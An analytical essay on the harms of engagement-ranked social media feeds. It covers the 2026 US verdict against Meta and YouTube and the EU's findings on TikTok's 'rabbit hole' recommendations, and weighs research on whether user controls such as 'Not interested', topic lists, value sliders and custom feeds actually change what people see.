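On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and that the apps had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found both companies' negligence to be a substantial factor in harming her. Jurors set compensation at $3 million and punitive damages at another $3 million, and held Meta responsible for 70%.

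According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether the apps had created them. This standard allowed for other causes, and the companies pointed to several. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The companies also argued that no scientific proof links social media to mental health problems, and Google maintained that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

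Because Section 230 made it hard to sue over posts that other people had written, Kaley's lawyers concentrated on infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. Some of her own evidence also had little to do with how software chooses posts. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received, which she could have done with a chronological feed. The verdict therefore supports the claim that the design of these apps harmed one person who had used them heavily since childhood, but it is much weaker evidence about engagement ranking.

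Her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting young users. In one, someone wrote that to succeed with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta knew it had users under 13 and valued young users, but they do not show how the app affected them.

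Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the court that keeping young people safe had always been a priority. If people felt they were not having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" This retention argument does not account for people who stay on impulse or because their friends do.

The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied both companies' requests for a new trial in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube did the same within a week. Neither has yet presented its full arguments. During the trial, both companies had questioned whether the evidence extended to matters that Section 230 protects, so an appeal court may have to decide how far a platform's design can be separated from the posts it shows.

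Kaley's case was a test for about 2,000 similar ones, so the appeal matters to many other people. But a jury's conclusion about a girl who was on YouTube at six cannot be extended to an adult who joined Instagram at 30. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. That case was about protecting young users from child predators, so it provides little evidence about feeds.

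Settlements are even weaker evidence of whether the accusations are true, because a company may settle either because it expects to lose or to avoid years of trials and the publication of more documents. In September 2026, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million and to change how its platform works for teenagers there. Meta settled with nearly every US state for up to $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on whether TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, commit to similar changes and comparable payments.

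### The Commission's findings on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, including their recommender systems, and to take effective measures to reduce them. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The July findings were about protecting minors. The table compares the February and November findings. The source for February is the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), and the source for November is the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

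| | Addictive design, 6 February | Rabbit holes, 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Features at issue | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Repeated recommendation of similar videos in the For You feed |
| What TikTok did not adequately assess | How these features could harm users, including signs of compulsive use such as minors' night-time use | How recommendations may lead users into rabbit holes |
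| Measures that seem not to work | Screen-time tools and parental controls | Attempts to vary the feed, and user controls such as "not interested" |
| Changes the Commission wants | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time, make controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly |

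In February, the Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos puts people's brains into "autopilot mode" and may reduce their self-control. It had reviewed TikTok's internal data and published research, and interviewed experts in fields including behavioural addiction. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment often overrode their time limits but still cut their use by 16%, which suggests that the problem is with particular tools and not with time limits in general. TikTok told Gizmodo that the Commission's findings were "categorically false" and that it would challenge them by every means available.

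The November findings address ranking more directly. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators reviewed about 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and in the design of recommendation systems. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". One such video may be harmless, but officials said that hundreds or thousands of the same kind can damage people's wellbeing.

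Removing illegal content or tightening the rules on individual posts would not solve this problem. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, in which the company accepts that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm people even when each video is allowed. TikTok rated the wider category of engagement risks as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

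Isola objects to how TikTok arrived at the lower rating. TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to break up runs of permitted videos, but part of its evidence was the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. Those removals can't show whether someone still gets five permitted videos about dieting in a row. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by what happened to their feeds. The report is therefore good evidence that the company knew of the risk but not that it had reduced it.

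The Commission says that TikTok's tools fail in practice because dispersion does not reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "not interested" stops working after a while. It says the button stops working because the software gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. If a woman presses it on one diet video, then watches the next six nearly to the end because they worry her, she has given the software one signal that she wants fewer such videos and six that she wants more.

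This result differs somewhat from Kaplan and colleagues' audit, in which the button cut cooking videos to about the level of a new account. However, they counted only the next 200 videos, so the button could work at first and lose its effect later. The Commission's finding on refreshing also resembles New York's allegation that Algo Refresh was only temporary, although the finding concerns Europe in recent years and the allegation concerns the US in 2023.

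Outsiders cannot check the Commission's tests because officials are keeping the methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. At the viewing speed estimated by Baumann and colleagues, one person would take about 150 hours to watch 20,000 videos. Estimating how common rabbit holes are from the tests would require knowing how many accounts the videos came from and how investigators chose those accounts. The Commission does not need that estimate under the DSA. It has to show that TikTok did not assess and reduce a risk properly, which could be true even if the average user came to no harm.

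TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, notes that there are no fixed deadlines and that officials, who describe TikTok as cooperative so far, would prefer a remedy to a fine. A separate dispute over advertising transparency ended in the same way in December 2025, when TikTok made binding commitments.

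### Giving up viewing time

The demand to stop using viewing time would probably alter TikTok more than any other change in the table. A Commission spokesman said that the company had to change its business model in Europe to comply. Users can hardly avoid revealing how long they watch, so dropping this signal would also give them more say over what the software learns about them. The feed would no longer show them more of something upsetting just because they had looked at it.

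Without viewing time, however, the software would have much less data, because users actively respond to only a few of the videos they see. Recommendations might become cruder, especially for people who rarely respond. Dropping viewing time would also remove only one cause of rabbit holes, because TikTok could keep optimising for likes and comments, and the Commission notes that liking videos about body image leads TikTok to recommend more of them.

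Asking people what they want has limits too. A teenager who feels hopeless may sincerely ask for videos by others who feel the same. She may find comfort in them, as some of Milton and colleagues' participants did in experiences like their own. A feed that followed her request exactly could still show her hundreds a day. A cap on repetition might protect her better, but TikTok would then be overriding the stated preference that the Commission wants it to follow.

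## Tests of giving users more control

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, which assumes that users have an effective way to say it. Platforms have offered buttons for this for years. Around 2022, two tests of YouTube's buttons reached almost opposite conclusions about "Not interested".

### Eleven per cent or 88%

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, used data from 22,722 volunteers with a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video YouTube suggested. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, assigned to that volunteer at random. The researchers counted "bad recommendations", meaning videos similar to one the volunteer had rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of them, removing a video from the watch history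 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

Mozilla overstates its findings when it says that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all, and that these people are right. DataEthics.eu reports that 39.3% of the people Mozilla surveyed felt the controls had no effect, and even the weakest button prevented about one bad recommendation in nine.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used bots to test ways of removing unwanted recommendations. Each bot watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, then repeatedly tried a single method of removing that topic. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. No method significantly reduced the topic in the suggestions beside a video, though watching the topic had not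 added much there either.

The bots did nothing but press the button, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube and could watch more videos like the ones they had rejected. Mozilla also counted videos resembling a particular rejected one, whereas Liu and colleagues counted videos from a list of channels. One of Mozilla's volunteers removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, and three months later was still getting videos about people who had eaten or drunk strange things. A button that works for someone who presses it every time can still disappoint someone who expects one press to be enough.

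The more recent TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues bears on the Commission's complaint that viewing time overrides the "not interested" button. Their bots watched each video on the unwanted topic before pressing the button, so the software got both signals, and the topic still declined. When bots later stopped pressing the button and went back to watching, the topic returned in 5 of 15 runs, less than half as often as after bots had only skipped the videos. Unlike the bots, a person would probably take up a new interest in the meantime, which might help push out the old topic.

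In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu and colleagues found that 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. Among those who had, 82.8% had used it against unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of the whole sample. They rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5 and thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better. That ranking contradicts the results from the bots but matches those from Mozilla's volunteers.

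### Asking in words

Meta now lets people say what they want to see in some of its feeds. Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" in the US in December 2025, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). The feature lists the topics the software infers a user likes, and the user can delete topics, add others, or name things to see less of.

Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a looser version on Threads, the company's rival to X. A user writes "Dear Algo" and a request in a public post, and the feed adjusts for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. This suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television show, but it is a poor fit for someone who wants fewer posts about dieting, since she would have to make the request publicly and repeat it every three days.

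A reporter who tried the Instagram tool added "snowboarding" and soon afterwards opened Reels to a clip with that label, though it showed skiing (Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*). The tool would not accept a request for fewer "ads" but did accept one for less "sponsored content". The reporter does not say whether this made any difference.

Better evidence comes from *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), in which Meta's own engineers describe the system behind the Instagram tool. A language model suggests interests from a person's recent activity, and the software discards those with too little activity to support them. If the person then adds painting as an interest, the software searches for painting videos, raises their scores for a while, and can reserve a few of the top places for them. The software stores additions and removals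 separately from its own guesses, so a later guess cannot overrule them.

In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests to be accurate. The engineers also switched off parts of the system, one after another, for random groups of users. They measured the share of a person's newly added interests that brought at least one matching video later the same day. The extra ranking points accounted for 8.7 percentage points of this share, the reserved places for 11.1, and the search for matching videos for 13.7.

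So the control does affect the feed, unlike the placebo that New York accuses TikTok of using. But one matching video in a day is a weak standard, and this test covers only adding topics, while people who complain about their feeds often want to remove something. The paper does report that removed topics reappear less often when the software also demotes similar videos.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe another Meta system, which takes requests by text, by voice or through one-tap buttons. It throws out posts that clash with the request and orders the rest by a weighted average:

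score = α × match with the request + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Suppose a woman asks for more cooking. A cooking clip has a match score of 0.9 and a predicted engagement of 0.2, while a clip of a quarrel has a match score of 0 and a predicted engagement of 0.8. If α, the weight given to her request, is 0.3, the quarrel ranks higher, by 0.56 to 0.41. If α is 0.5, the cooking clip ranks higher, by 0.55 to 0.40. The order changes at an α of 0.4. She can word her request however she likes, but none of the ways of entering it lets her set α, so the company still decides how much the request counts.

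Xu and colleagues report that the system improved relevance and users' sentiment in live tests. Typed commands had more uneven results in a three-month test on the home page of a large Asian retailer. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) found the largest improvement, 3.3%, among people with a moderate history of complaints, and no benefit among those who were chronically dissatisfied.

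Companies ran all of these tests except the reporter's. Outside researchers could run an audit fairly easily by giving pairs of bots the same history, having one of each pair remove a topic, and counting how often the topic came back over several months.

### Sliders for values

A user may care more about the values a post expresses than about its topic. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets users rank posts by the 19 values on Schwartz's scale. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The software ranks posts by a weighted sum, as X's does. If the user sets caring to 1, power to −0.5 and the rest to 0, a post that scores 4 for caring and 0 for power gets 4, while a post that scores 5 for caring and 6 for power gets 2.

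The researchers tested whether people could recognise the feed they had asked for. Participants saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one in the new order, and had to say which was which. In the first experiment, with 141 people, each new order was based on a single value that mattered to the participant, according to a questionnaire. In the second, 250 people moved the sliders themselves. Some could change only one, others up to five, and one group all 19.

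Guessing would give 50%, so the raw figures flatter the tool. The last column assumes that people either recognised the feed or guessed.

| Weights | Correct choices | Implied recognition |
|---|---|---|
| One value, from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider, set by the user | 72.6% | 45% |
| Two or more sliders, set by the user | 61.5% | 23% |

People picked the right feed less often when they moved a second slider, but accuracy did not clearly keep falling as they moved more. The trend across all numbers of sliders was not statistically significant, and the researchers compared one slider with several only after noticing the drop in their data. People also recognised some values much more easily than others, picking the right feed about 90% of the time for caring and 47% of the time for avoiding upsetting others.

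If a user can't tell the feed she designed from her previous one, she can't know whether her sliders work. The sliders may still be useful, because a feed can improve without her noticing. The experiments measured recognition and effort, but not whether people would rather keep the new feed.

The paper also finds almost no correlation (0.06) between the new order and X's, and concludes that current ranking does not reflect the values people want to see. This doesn't follow, since shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero.

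### Feeds built from a description

*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds feeds without using engagement unless the user asks for it. The user describes a feed in ordinary language, and Bonsai suggests sources and rules, which the user can edit. It then collects posts from Bluesky, scores them against the description, and orders them by the user's chosen mix of relevance, recency and popularity.

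Fifteen Bluesky users, nearly all of them academics, tried it for at least a week and built 36 feeds. Fifteen of the feeds included instructions to exclude something, such as "outrage-farming content" or any mention of the US. Seven people then checked 420 posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' descriptions. They judged 70% relevant and 16% irrelevant, and thought another 7% should have been excluded. Despite these errors, several participants thought the feeds were better than what they had. One participant, who followed researchers for their research, could now avoid their posts about politics.

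Participants also liked being able to press "like" without affecting their feed. One said that on Bonsai a like or a reply no longer had to mean "I want to see this more", a confusion that Milton and colleagues' participants complained about. Others were already content with their existing feeds. One felt that pressing "not interested" on Twitter and being careful about clicks gave them "a really good feed".

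### Training a feed by hand

Choosing clicks carefully is probably the oldest way for users to control a feed. People like posts they want more of, scroll quickly past things they fear the software will register as interest, or watch a video to the end out of loyalty to its maker. This requires no new feature, but users have to guess at the rules and constantly monitor their own behaviour. It also weakens the companies' argument from revealed preference, because a like given to train the software is closer to a stated preference, and the records don't distinguish it from any other like.

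*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of platforms with recommendation feeds, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with posts, or avoided them, to influence what other people saw. Book lovers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to engage with marginalised authors who they believe the algorithm suppresses.

The paper uses game theory to work out when this succeeds. In its model, the platform learns tastes from patterns that many people share, and cannot learn the weakest patterns. In a simple version, 100 readers like the same popular book and nine others like the same obscure book. The strength of a pattern here is the square root of the number of readers who share it, so 10 for the popular book and 3 for the obscure one. If the platform detects only patterns with a strength of at least 4, it never learns that the nine readers like the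 obscure book, and offers them the popular one.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 also engage with the obscure book, each with a fraction of the enthusiasm they show for the popular one. By the same calculation, the weaker pattern reaches 4 when that fraction is about 0.68. The nine readers then get their book, and nobody else's recommendations get worse. If the fraction goes above 1, the software wrongly infers that the 20 prefer the obscure book and recommends it to them too.

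These campaigns are meant as protests, but Fedorova and colleagues show that they can benefit the platform. Its recommendations improve, and if it values engagement for its own sake, it gets more of that too. Companies therefore have little reason to prevent these campaigns.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a recommender on records from Goodreads, a site for readers, after adding invented interactions. Recommendations for niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the simulated campaign enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, and a real campaign would probably enlist far fewer. Anyone with enough accounts could also use the method, including people who want to stop an author's books from being recommended.

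### Legal rights to switch off

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer people in the EU a feed that is not based on profiling, which means using data about them personally, and to make this option easy to select. Such a feed can still be ranked by engagement. For example, a list of the most-watched videos in the country depends on what other people watch, even though it uses no profile of the viewer.

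Platforms hire outside auditors to check compliance. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares the auditors' reports. For YouTube, the accounting firm EY said it had inspected recommendations before and after changing the settings and found that the user's choice affected them. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed in two nearly identical reports that users could find and change the option. The Facebook and Instagram checks would not detect a setting that had no effect, and none of the checks shows whether users understand what they are choosing.

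The EU's proposed KIDS Act would bar platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they choose what to show children. Its effect would depend on how much weight platforms had to give other signals. Australia's draft legislation would require platforms to let users opt out of personalised recommendations.

An opt-out offers little to people who like personalisation but dislike the kind they get, and the surveys by Harrison and Cybersmile suggest there are many such people. When Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, announced new ways to reach the "Your Algorithm" controls, the most-liked replies asked for something simpler, a feed of the accounts people follow (Net Influencer's *Instagram Tests New Ways to Surface ‘Your Algorithm’ Controls*). The people who replied may not be typical, but neither topic lists nor a ban on profiling would necessarily give them that feed.

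### Defaults and effort

Social Media Today predicts that most people will not use Instagram's tool, even though they say they want control. It offers no data, but Gauthier and colleagues' experiment gives some support, since most participants had been using X's default feed. However, nearly half of the YouTube users in Liu and colleagues' survey had tried "Not interested". Whether people use a control probably depends on how much effort it takes. Low average use may also not reflect use among the people who need a control most.

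Few people use these controls, which is a good reason not to treat them as a substitute for a decent default. A company that can answer every complaint by pointing to a settings page has left users to fix the feed that bothers them. Nii Ahene, the founder of Net Influencer, said Instagram's tool is about "offloading liability". This is speculation, but the risk of shifting the work to users exists whatever Meta's motives are. Adults in distress and children are the least likely to revise a list of interests.

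Controlling a feed can also take considerable work. Some of El Malki and colleagues' participants felt that maintaining a feed wasn't worth the effort once it was good enough. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, criticise today's settings as blunt on/off switches. They showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok in which users could set how much each kind of data counted and whether recent behaviour mattered more than old. Participants welcomed the influence this would give them, but they were trying it once, with researchers present, and five more sliders would add to the work of maintaining a feed.

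Users could avoid having to configure their own feeds by sharing the work. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose that communities publish feeds for others to use, and that users vote each day on what a platform should favour. Voting would require no configuration, but users in the minority would still get a feed that other people had chosen.

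### When people ask for the wrong thing

Even controls that worked perfectly would give people only what they managed to ask for. One Bonsai user could not find words for a kind of post he disliked, which was not quite an advertisement, and another struggled to describe her sense of humour. A participant whose mental health suffered from news of a conflict felt it was wrong to list it as something to avoid, because the people living through the conflict could not tune it out.

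A clear request can also have results that the person would not welcome. For example, the feeds that Milli and colleagues built from the tweets people wanted were one-sided. A Bonsai user noticed the same danger and said that writing such rules "just feels bad", though she thought ordinary feeds created an echo chamber anyway. Having to write the rule at least made her think about the danger.

How a platform asks users what they want may therefore matter as much as whether it asks. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people first describe a feed in their own way, then describe it again with more help. Some get an AI interviewer, and others get written prompts about what the feed is for and how they want to feel while using it. They then see both feeds and say which they prefer. A preference for the second would suggest that people's first answers, which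 most current tools act on, are a poor guide to what they want.

Several Bonsai users wanted to point to examples of what they'd like to see instead of describing it. One recalled the judge who could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it. This would bring back a button much like the "like" button, except that pressing it would mean only "more of this". A user could still congratulate a friend on her marathon without getting more running videos.
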